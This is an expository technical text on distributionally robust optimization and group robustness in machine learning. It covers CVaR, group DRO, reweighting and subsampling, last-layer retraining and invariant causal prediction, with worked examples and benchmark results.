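Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on 10% of people and 0.1 on the rest, for an average of 0.19. The worst-off fifth consists of that 10% and another 10% with a loss of 0.1, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.55. Minimising the dual form over η gives the same value. The minimum is at η = 0.1, where 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.55, while η = 0 gives 0.95 and η = 0.5 gives 0.75. A second model with a loss of 0.2 for everyone has a slightly worse average, 0.20, but its CVaR is also 0.20. ERM would select the first model and CVaR training the second.

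### Groups that shrink when a model serves them badly

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a case where neglecting a small group makes it smaller. A company retrains a model on data from its current users. People whom the model serves badly leave, the next training set contains fewer like them, and ERM then serves the remaining ones even worse. If group k has λₖ users and average loss Rₖ, a fraction ν(Rₖ) of them stay and bₖ new ones arrive, the next round starts with

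λₖ · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

users from that group. Even two groups of equal size can drift apart. Say one group wants the answer −1, the other wants +1, and the loss is the distance from the wanted answer. Any answer in between has the same average loss, but as soon as one group is slightly larger, the best average comes from giving that group exactly what it wants.

One simulation repeatedly retrained a linear classifier on two groups of users. Each group gained 1,000 new users per round, and users stayed in proportion to the model's accuracy for them. A single classifier could serve both groups well, and ERM started close to it, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

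They used a chi-square set instead of CVaR. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the users, a radius of (1/α − 1)² is enough for the worst-case loss to bound every group's loss. For α = 0.2 this radius is 16, which is larger than necessary, because the cap on q/p implies that a group of that size has a chi-square divergence of at most 1/α − 1 = 4.

Hashimoto and colleagues also built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and had 1,000 online workers retype tweets with them. They used the workers' ratings to simulate repeated retraining. For the African-American English group, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English group. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the researchers assigned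 each worker a dialect to retype and did not observe real users staying or leaving.

### Why DRO fails when the loss counts errors

The chi-square bound is tightest when everybody in a group has the same loss. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, members of the same group usually have different losses. The worst fraction α then consists of errors first, and of correct answers only once the errors run out, so

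CVaR_α = min(1, error rate / α).

A classifier's CVaR never decreases as its error rate increases. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR, and that no training method can achieve a lower one. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out that if α is smaller than every available model's error rate, CVaR is 1 for all of them.

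Model A, which did badly on rural patients, had an average error rate of 14%, and Model B, which did equally well on rural and city patients, had one of 15%. At α = 0.2, their CVaRs are 70% and 75%, so Model A still scores better. Its errors consist of 9 percentage points from the city and 5 from the countryside, and the worst-case distribution pools them all, so the fact that half the rural patients get a wrong prediction doesn't affect the result.

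The same happens with the core feature and the shortcut.

| Rule | Error in training | CVaR at α = 1/2 | CVaR at α = 1/6 | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | 15% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow the core feature | 25% | 50% | 100% | 25% |

The last two columns show that DRO fails even though its ambiguity set is large enough to contain the deployment distribution. Cases where the shortcut is wrong are six times as common in deployment as in training, which the set for α = 1/6 allows. The guarantee also holds, since the shortcut's error in deployment is no higher than the 90% bound. DRO still selects the shortcut, because the same set contains a distribution on which the core feature is always wrong.

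Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for every f-divergence, the classifier with the lower average error on the source also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst-case error has already reached 100%.

In practice, training minimizes a surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss, because the number of errors gives no useful gradient. A surrogate also depends on how confident the model is, so DRO can rank models differently from ERM. But Hu and colleagues show that if the model can represent any function, then for the usual surrogates and a differentiable f, DRO still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the source distribution.

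A more limited model, such as a linear classifier, has to trade some examples off against others, so DRO can give a different answer from ERM. Hu and colleagues prove that for binary classification, a stationary point of DRO (where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss function, which penalizes large losses more heavily. The steeper loss can move the decision boundary towards a neglected group, as in the simulation with shrinking groups, or towards mislabelled examples. With linear models, f-divergence DRO had a higher average error rate than ERM on all eight datasets tested, and by the theorem its worst-case error rate was no better.

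The negative result also does not cover models that randomize their predictions. Zhai and colleagues consider five classifiers, each 90% accurate, at least four of which are right on every example. Each alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. Picking one at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the CVaR to 0.2, because no example has more than a one-in-five chance of an error. Their training method builds such collections of classifiers, and it achieved lower CVaR than single deterministic models on four benchmark datasets. However, a randomized model can give the same patient different answers on different days, and a hospital might reasonably object to that.

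In regression, training and evaluation usually share a loss function, so robustness in training carries over to evaluation. In the flats example, with no city column and most listings from Manhattan, ERM predicts about $2,870, which is roughly $200 too low for Manhattan and $1,820 too high for Pittsburgh. Duchi and Namkoong show that if rents vary around their averages in the same bell-shaped way in both cities, the CVaR prediction approaches the midpoint between the two averages, about $2,060, as α approaches zero. This prediction is off by about $1,010 in each city, which is the smallest worst-case error possible for a single number but still too large to help someone looking for a flat.

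### Worst cases that no real target resembles

In the table above, the core feature lost because of a population in which it is wrong for everyone. No such population exists in the example, where the core feature is right 75% of the time everywhere. Researchers call this problem over-pessimism, meaning that training sacrifices performance to protect against a distribution that will never occur. Liu and colleagues found that DRO's worst-case distribution for income prediction was too conservative compared with the actual targets.

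A more flexible model does not solve the problem. At α = 1/6, we can reweight the training data so that neither feature carries any information about the label. Every rule is then wrong half the time, so no model can guarantee an error below 50%. If the model outputs probabilities and we use the logistic loss, the optimal prediction is 50% for every case, which again does not use the core feature, even though that feature has a 25% error in deployment.

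Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to weighting each example separately. The worst-case distribution then puts more weight on examples with high losses, whether or not they have anything else in common. They propose giving all the examples in a group the same weight, which requires somebody to define the groups.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) proposes a restriction that needs no groups. The weights can depend only on the inputs X, so two patients with identical records always count equally, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other. Suppose the records show which hospital a patient attended, and errors are spread evenly within each hospital. At α = 0.1, Model A's worst case is now the rural patients, at 50%, against 15% for Model B, and the ranking finally reverses. The average loss for each value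 of X is hard to estimate when nearly every patient's record is unique, so the method minimizes an upper bound instead. The method protects only against X-shift. In training, the shortcut is right 65% of the time when it disagrees with the core feature, and reweighting the inputs cannot change that.

Other work changes the shape of the ambiguity set. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, build it from a generative model, so it includes new inputs but only ones consistent with the training data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses held-out data to adjust the distance that defines the set, and reports lower and more stable regret in a study of outages. Both methods learn the shape from source data, so they work best when the real shift resembles variation already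 in those data.

DRO also has difficulty with outliers, because a recording error and a member of a neglected group can both have a high loss, and it gives more weight to both. Classical robust statistics instead reduces the influence of extreme points. Kuhn and colleagues note that many of its estimators correspond to optimizing for the best distribution in an ambiguity set rather than the worst. We cannot determine from the loss alone which approach a dataset needs.

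The size of the set matters as well as its shape. To choose the size, Duchi and Namkoong suggest sorting the training data into five equal groups by the value of Y, training with several radii, and keeping the model that does best on its worst held-out group. This worked well in their simulations, but it uses differences within the source data as a stand-in for the unknown shift. Larger sets also need more data. With n training examples, the excess worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a chi-square set, but only to 1/∛n for one of the larger sets they analyse, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the excess loss takes about four times as many examples for the chi-square set and eight times as many for the larger one.

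### How much caution pays on the actual target

Most theory about DRO bounds either the loss on the source or the worst loss in the set. Neither bound shows how well a cautious model will do on the actual target. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess loss on the target for ERM, Wasserstein DRO and a newer method called robust satisficing. Excess loss is the loss beyond that of the best possible decision for the target.

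Robust satisficing has no ambiguity set. The user names an acceptable loss τ, somewhat above the lowest achievable on the training data, and the method finds the decision with the smallest k such that

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ + k · W(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q,

where P̂ is the training data and W is the Wasserstein distance. The loss may exceed τ under a shift, but only in proportion to the size of the shift, and k is the rate.

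Let d be the distance between source and target, and L the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. Each bound has one term for how much the shift can raise the loss and another for how much guarding against the shift can worsen performance.

| Method | Exposure to the shift | Price of caution |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | L × d | none |
| DRO with radius r | L × distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set | the most that the loss of the source's best decision can rise within the set |
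| Robust satisficing with tolerance ε | k × d, where k is at most L | ε, the extra training loss allowed |

All three bounds also include a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n and the difference between the lowest achievable losses on source and target. Increasing the radius brings the set closer to the target until the set covers it, but also increases the loss added by caution. The analysis assumes that the loss changes gradually as the data move, so it does not apply directly to error rates.

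Li and colleagues illustrate the bounds with the loss |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1 and z always equals 1 in the source. ERM gives x = 1, which has no loss in the source but a loss of 2 if z is 3 in the target. DRO with a radius of 0.5 also gives x = 1, so it has the same target loss, and its bound is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, the same as ERM's. Satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. Its loss is 0.6 in the source but only 0.2 in the target, and its bound is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 = 1.4. When the radius is no larger than the shift, DRO's bound improves on ERM's only if the sensitivity of the source's best decision to the worst shift is less than L, and here it equals L.

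Which method has the better bound depends on what we know about the shift. If we know its size but not its direction, we can set the DRO radius to that size, so the set covers the target and the exposure term disappears. Given the same information, satisficing loses about as much to caution and still has an exposure of k × d, so DRO has the better bound.

If we know the direction of the shift but have to guess its size, satisficing can do better than DRO when the guess is far too low. Its exposure is smaller than DRO's whenever the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L times the true distance, or 60% of it when k/L = 0.4. Satisficing also gives up less for caution, because the amount it gives up is based on the loss under the guessed target, while DRO's covers every direction. Once the guess reaches the true size, DRO covers the target but still gives up more for caution, and the bounds no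 longer show which method is better.

These are comparisons of upper bounds, so Li and colleagues also simulated a newsvendor with two products, where running out of the second costs more. They allowed only average demand to shift, because Wasserstein DRO over unrestricted shifts gives the same orders as ERM for this problem. When the size of the shift was known and they tried 500 random directions, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. DRO gained most when demand rose for the second product, since it had ordered more of that product in advance. When the direction was known but the size had to be guessed, satisficing could beat DRO if demand rose mainly for the second product and the guess was far too small. If demand rose mainly for the first product, both methods protected against a shortage of the wrong product, and satisficing got worse quickly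 as the guess increased.

Which method works best also depends on the costs of a wrong decision. In a second application, ten stores order stock before they know demand, and can later move goods between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. When demand rose by much more than guessed, satisficing had lower total costs than DRO. When the guess was too high and early orders cost only 5 per unit, stores using DRO ordered far too much stock, and DRO did worse than both satisficing and ERM. When early orders cost 20 per unit, stores using DRO ordered more cautiously, and DRO could beat satisficing.

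## What can be done when the groups are known and labelled?

As mentioned above, Hu and colleagues proposed that DRO should give all the examples in a group the same weight. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this idea into a practical method for large neural networks, called group DRO. It looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

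min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; X, Y)],

where E_g is the average over group g. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, and the worst of these is simply the worst group on its own. Somebody has to record the group of every training example, but the finished model does not need to know the group of a new case.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. The weights start out equal and always add up to 1. Training then repeats four steps:

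1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ(θ; x, y)), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ(θ; x, y), where η_θ is the learning rate.

Suppose there are two groups with weights of 0.5, the step size η_q is 0.1, and the example drawn has a loss of 2. Its group's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.61, or 0.55 after the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A group with persistently high losses keeps gaining weight, so its examples produce larger updates to the model until its loss falls. An earlier version of the method selected the group with the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. For convex losses, they prove that the excess worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to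 1/√T after T steps. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

### Why large networks can defeat it

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a shortcut that works for most of the training examples.

Waterbirds consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each type appear on the matching background. The 4,795 training images include 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether the person is blond. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. The smallest group is the 1,387 blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second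 of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When the second sentence contains a word such as "no" or "never", 76% of the pairs are contradictions, compared with 30% otherwise.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group of the test data.

| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
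| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the rarest group. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, a network that nearly minimizes the average loss also nearly minimizes the worst-group loss. The networks fail on the rare groups only at test time, because they can fit the 56 training examples of waterbirds on land without learning to recognize others.

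Group DRO works when the model is prevented from fitting the training data perfectly. This can be done by stopping training early or by using a strong L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised this penalty to 10,000 times its usual value on Waterbirds, so the model could no longer fit every group perfectly. ERM then fit the rare group poorly, with a worst-group accuracy of 36% even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. On the test data, worst-group accuracy was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO. The penalty also worked on CelebA, but on MultiNLI only early stopping helped.

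Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing. Under the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost only 1.0. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune, pushes training toward a lower loss on small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

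These results made group DRO the standard method for labelled groups, but ERM can do much better than the table suggests. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data. ERM then reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds, against 86.9% and 87.1% for group DRO. Group DRO kept a lead of about 10 points only on MultiNLI.

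### The choice of groups decides the outcome

In the earlier example with a core feature and a shortcut, ERM follows the shortcut. Whether group DRO does better depends on how we define the groups. We can use the two training environments as groups, or form four groups from the label and the value of the shortcut. The table shows the accuracy of the two rules under each definition.

| Rule | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Groups where shortcut and label agree | Groups where they disagree |
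|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | 90% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow the core feature | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On the same data, group DRO can pick a different feature depending on how the groups are defined. When the groups are the environments, it picks the shortcut, because the shortcut's worst-group accuracy is 80% and the core feature's is 75%. When the groups are formed from label and shortcut, the shortcut's worst-group accuracy is 0%, so group DRO picks the core feature.

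The deployment data are a mixture of the four groups but not of the two environments, so the 75% guarantee applies in deployment and the 80% guarantee does not. The shortcut rule scores only 10% there.

The example has the same percentages as Colored MNIST, a benchmark in which the task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are wrong, and colour is the shortcut. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) used environments as groups and reports 10.0% accuracy in the reversed environment for both group DRO and ERM. Group DRO reached only 37.4% even when its settings were tuned on data from the reversed environment, which would not be available in practice. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) also trained on two such environments and reports a worst-case risk of about 0.90 for group DRO and 0.95 for ERM. By contrast, Jo, Kim and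 Chae (2025) formed groups from label and colour in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. Worst-group accuracy was 3.4% for ERM and 73.1% for group DRO, close to the 75% that is achievable when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

Group DRO therefore requires someone to suspect the right shortcut in advance, at least roughly. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick worked because it is closely related to gender. If an attribute were unrelated to the shortcut, the shortcut would be equally reliable in every group with the same label, and group DRO would not discourage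 the model from using it.

### Simpler uses of the same labels

If we give the four groups in the example equal weight, the shortcut agrees with the label exactly half the time and carries no information about the label. The best rule on the reweighted data then relies on the core feature, and we can find it without worst-case training.

Reweighting draws from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the group DRO solution minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting of the data. But finding the right weights amounts to solving the DRO problem, and for neural networks they may not exist. Equal weights are a guess, and a poor one if some groups are harder to learn than others. On MultiNLI, equal weighting gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%.

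Balanced subsampling keeps the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each of the others. This leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and about 3% of CelebA, yet Idrissi and colleagues found that it matched or beat reweighting on both. One reason is that it depends less on regularization. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without regularization converges to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, so reweighting the examples does not move it. Subsampling removes some of these closest examples, so the boundary can move. The theory covers only linear models, but deep networks behaved similarly. Averaged over four datasets, weak regularization lowered worst-group accuracy by 12 points for reweighting and 10 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. Subsampling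 was also faster, taking 5 minutes for a pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

The method that needs the least compute changes only the last layer of the network, which combines the learned features into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train a network with ERM and no group labels. They then replace the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

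This can work only if ERM has already learned the core features, which Kirichenko and colleagues tested. A network trained on Waterbirds was 73.8% accurate on its worst group, but 93.7% accurate when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any birds on the wrong background. The networks had learned to recognize the birds, but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with an easy digit in the top half and the object to classify in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training and the objects were cars and trucks, however, the network's features did not contain enough information to recover the core feature well.

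The next table compares worst-group accuracies. The last row comes from Kirichenko and colleagues and the others from Idrissi and colleagues.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Balanced subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

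The Waterbirds column makes last-layer retraining look better than it is. The held-out images used for retraining are split evenly between land and water for each type of bird, so they include more waterbirds on land than the training set does. When Jo and colleagues retrained the last layer on training data instead, they got 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO performs best on MultiNLI because the dataset's shortcut is mild. Only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features. Subsampling discards about 96% of the data to remove this small problem. Group DRO can instead raise the weight of the affected groups only as much as their losses require.

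Later comparisons rank last-layer retraining and group DRO differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found that with known groups, last-layer retraining scored 91.0% on Waterbirds and group DRO 78.6%, but on CelebA the two were about equal, at 90.4% and 89.0%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO did better on most of its datasets, and attributes this to group DRO's use of all the training data and its ability to change every layer. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), worst-group accuracy after retraining varies greatly depending on whether the groups are balanced by discarding, repeating or reweighting examples. Exact balance may not be necessary, however, since several retraining methods remained robust with unequal groups in *Guiding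 Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026).

Last-layer retraining works best against shortcuts and unequal class sizes. Across the datasets that Yang and colleagues tested, balanced retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where shortcuts were the main problem and by 11.9 points where one class was rare. It made no difference where certain attributes were rare, which suggests that the network had not learned good features for those cases. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, retraining could help the worst group but the model remained susceptible to shortcuts.

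All these methods also use group labels to choose their settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points for subsampling, 15 for group DRO and 17 for reweighting. Even ERM lost 16. A developer who can afford only a few group labels should therefore spend them on held-out data, where they can serve both to select a model and to retrain its last layer. (Later sections turn to methods that try to find the groups without labels.)

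### When a group changes inside

Group DRO lets the proportions of the groups change but assumes that each group has the same distribution in deployment as in training. This assumption is doubtful when a group is small. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land may not represent all waterbirds on land, and a hospital's few rural patients may all come from one village.

Jo and colleagues respond with a hierarchical ambiguity set, which contains the distributions

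Q = Σ_g β_g Q_g, with W∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε/√n_g for every group g.

The weights β_g can take any values that add up to 1, as in group DRO. Each group's distribution can also move away from its training version P_g, and smaller groups can move further. The method measures this movement with W∞, a variant of the Wasserstein distance that limits how far any single example moves, rather than the average. It uses distances between features in the network's second-to-last layer, because distances between raw pixels mean little. No example may change its label.

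The algorithm adds one step to group DRO. After drawing an example, it shifts the example's features in the direction that increases the loss most, up to the permitted distance. It then uses the loss on the shifted example to update the group's weight and the model.

To test the method, Jo and colleagues made the rarest group look different in training and testing. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses, but all of those in the test data did. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in testing. In Colored MNIST, they rotated the test images of the rare group by 90 degrees.

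| Change in the rarest group | Group DRO | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, glasses | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, different species | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Colored MNIST, rotation | 65.9% | 71.8% |

On the original CelebA test, group DRO scored 89.3% and the hierarchical method 90.4%, so their scores fell by about 30 and 18 points when the blond men had glasses. The hierarchical method's drop is smaller but still large. Its ambiguity set allows small shifts in every direction, but the real change may not be one of them. The changes tested are also deliberately extreme, and on unchanged data the method's advantage is about a point or less.

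Scores on the modified Waterbirds test are higher than on the original because three landbird species are wrongly labelled "waterbird" in the original dataset, an error that Jo and colleagues removed from the modified version. Correcting the labels in the original raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. Many published differences between methods on Waterbirds are only a point or two, which is smaller than the effect of these wrong labels.

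### What the other groups pay

In the most heavily tuned experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. These drops are smaller than the gains for the worst group, but they apply to many more cases. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 62.6% to 89.0% and lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 91.4%. The worst group is blond men, who make up 180 of the 19,962 people in the test set. Group DRO therefore classified about 48 more blond men correctly but made about 740 more errors overall.

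Whether this is a loss depends on how common each group will be where the model is used. If all four groups were equally common, group DRO's accuracy would be 92.6% and ERM's 86.9%. Similarly, of the hospital models discussed earlier, Model A errs on 10% of city patients and 50% of rural ones, while Model B errs on 15% of both. Model A therefore makes fewer errors overall only if fewer than one in eight patients are rural. A hospital that expects the rural share to rise above that should choose Model B even if it cares only about average accuracy.

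If rural patients remain one in ten, the choice becomes ethical. Among 1,000 patients, Model B makes 35 fewer errors than Model A on rural patients but 45 more on city patients. Someone who counts every patient equally will prefer Model A, since ten fewer people get a wrong prediction. The case for Model B is that Model A is wrong for half the rural patients, so the whole rural community bears the system's risks and gets almost no benefit. Yang and colleagues note that when the groups are demographic, maximizing worst-group performance is the same as minimax fairness, which judges a system by how it treats the group it serves worst.

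Taken literally, the worst-group standard gives no weight to errors in any other group. A model that errs on 15% of both rural and city patients counts as better than one that errs on 16% of rural patients and only 1% of city patients. A group whose outcomes are inherently hard to predict can also stay the worst whatever the model does, and training then concentrates on it even when large improvements are available elsewhere. Comparing each group's error with the lowest achievable for that group would avoid this, but it would require estimating that minimum from the little data a small group provides.

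The general version of the hierarchical set includes a limit on how far the group proportions can move from those in training. A limit of zero gives the ordinary average, no limit gives the worst group, and other limits fall between the two. Jo and colleagues use no limit in their experiments, but a hospital could choose one that reflects how much its mix of patients might change, or how much extra weight it thinks the worst-off deserve.

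Group DRO can also worsen measures other than accuracy. One is precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues found that precision for the class where it was lowest fell from 76.4% with ERM to 61.5% with group DRO. They warn that this trade-off is alarming in medical diagnosis, where a model can miss fewer patients in the worst group but raise more false alarms. *STaR-DRO* (2026) found a similar conflict in models that produce structured annotations of text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO lowered the average group loss, but it also lowered the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, by 2.1 points for broad categories and 1.4 for finer ones.

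## Can differences between environments reveal which relationships will last?

Group DRO avoids a shortcut only if somebody already suspects it, but differences between environments can expose a shortcut nobody suspected. In the core-and-shortcut example, the shortcut's reliability fell from 90% to 80% between environments, while the core feature's stayed at 75%. Several methods look for relationships that stay the same across the training environments and base their predictions on those alone. They assume that these relationships will also hold in a new environment, and the main argument for this assumption comes from the theory of causation.

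### Why causes should be more dependable than effects

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and some random noise. For example:

- X₁ = noise with variance 1
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance 1
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ could be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the damage to an organ, and X₂ a blood test that reflects the damage. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If a hospital buys a less precise blood analyser, the equation for X₂ changes, but exposure causes as much damage as before. The distribution of Y given its direct causes therefore stays the same under any intervention that does not change Y's equation. The distribution of Y given X₂ can change, however, because it depends on the analyser.

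This argument holds only if Y's equation does not change and the data include all of Y's direct causes, or at least those whose distribution varies. Real data often violate these conditions. In the rent example, if the data have no city column, even the true effect of a flat's size can look different in Manhattan and Pittsburgh.

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) studies the hypothesis that a distribution shift usually changes only a few of a system's causal mechanisms. If so, a description that gets the direction of causation wrong will tend to have more changing mechanisms than the correct one.

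Suppose 30% of patients at each of two hospitals have a disease. A test is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy at the first hospital, and for 80% and 20% at the second. In the causal direction, from disease to test result, the hospitals differ only in how the result depends on the disease. In the reverse direction, they differ both in the share of positive results, which is 34% at the first and 38% at the second, and in the probability of disease after a positive result, which is 79% at the first and 63% at the second.

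Perry and colleagues prove that this always happens with two variables and one changed mechanism, unless the numbers cancel exactly. They cancel in the core-and-shortcut example because its labels are evenly split. The shortcut is therefore +1 half the time in both environments, and we count one change in either direction. For larger systems, Perry and colleagues count the changed mechanisms under each candidate causal graph, over all pairs of environments, and prove that no graph has a lower count than the true one. They assume that no hidden variable influences several recorded variables within an environment.

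### Testing every set of variables

For prediction we need only the causes of Y, not the whole graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced a method for finding them called invariant causal prediction (ICP). If the set of direct causes has a stable relationship to Y, it must be among the sets that pass a test of stability. ICP therefore works as follows:

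1. For every set of input variables, including the empty set, fit a regression of Y on that set.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every environment.
3. Keep each set that the test does not reject at level α, and report only the variables that belong to all the sets kept.

A fast version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the mean and variance of its errors differ between environments.

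We can try this on the toxin example with three hospitals. Hospital A follows the equations above. At hospital B, exposure varies more, with a variance of 4. Hospital C has the less precise analyser, whose noise has a variance of 4. With plenty of data, the regressions give these results:

| Variables used | Quantity | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y | 2 | 5 | 2 |
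| X₁ | Weight on X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | Weight on X₂ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| X₁ and X₂ | Weights on each | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |

With data from hospitals A and B, both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass the test. The second set passes because both hospitals use the same kind of analyser. ICP returns the only variable in both sets, X₁, which is the true cause.

This caution increases error at hospitals A and B, where the rule that uses X₁ alone has a mean squared error of 1, compared with 0.5 for the rule that averages X₁ and X₂. In general, if the analyser's noise has variance v, the averaging rule's error is (1 + v)/4, so it does worse than X₁ alone once v exceeds 3. At hospital C its error is 1.25. No one could have detected this risk from the data at A and B, because nothing about the analyser differed between them.

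With data from A and C, {X₁} and the empty set both pass, the latter because Y has the same distribution at both hospitals. The two sets share no variables, so ICP reports no causes. Ruling out every set except {X₁} requires data from all three hospitals.

The coverage guarantee explains this behaviour. Write S* for the true set of causes and Ŝ for the set that ICP reports. Then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

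The guarantee holds because a valid test keeps the true set S* with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever S* is kept, the variables common to all the kept sets must lie inside it, however many other sets pass by mistake. At α = 0.05, ICP therefore has at most a 5% chance of selecting any variable that is not a cause. The guarantee does not limit how many causes ICP misses, and an empty output always satisfies it.

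The answer is empty whenever the environments are too alike, or the samples too small, for the test to reject the empty set. It can also be empty when two variables carry nearly the same information, because a set with only the first and a set with only the second can both pass. If no set passes, one of the assumptions is probably false, for example because Y's own equation changed.

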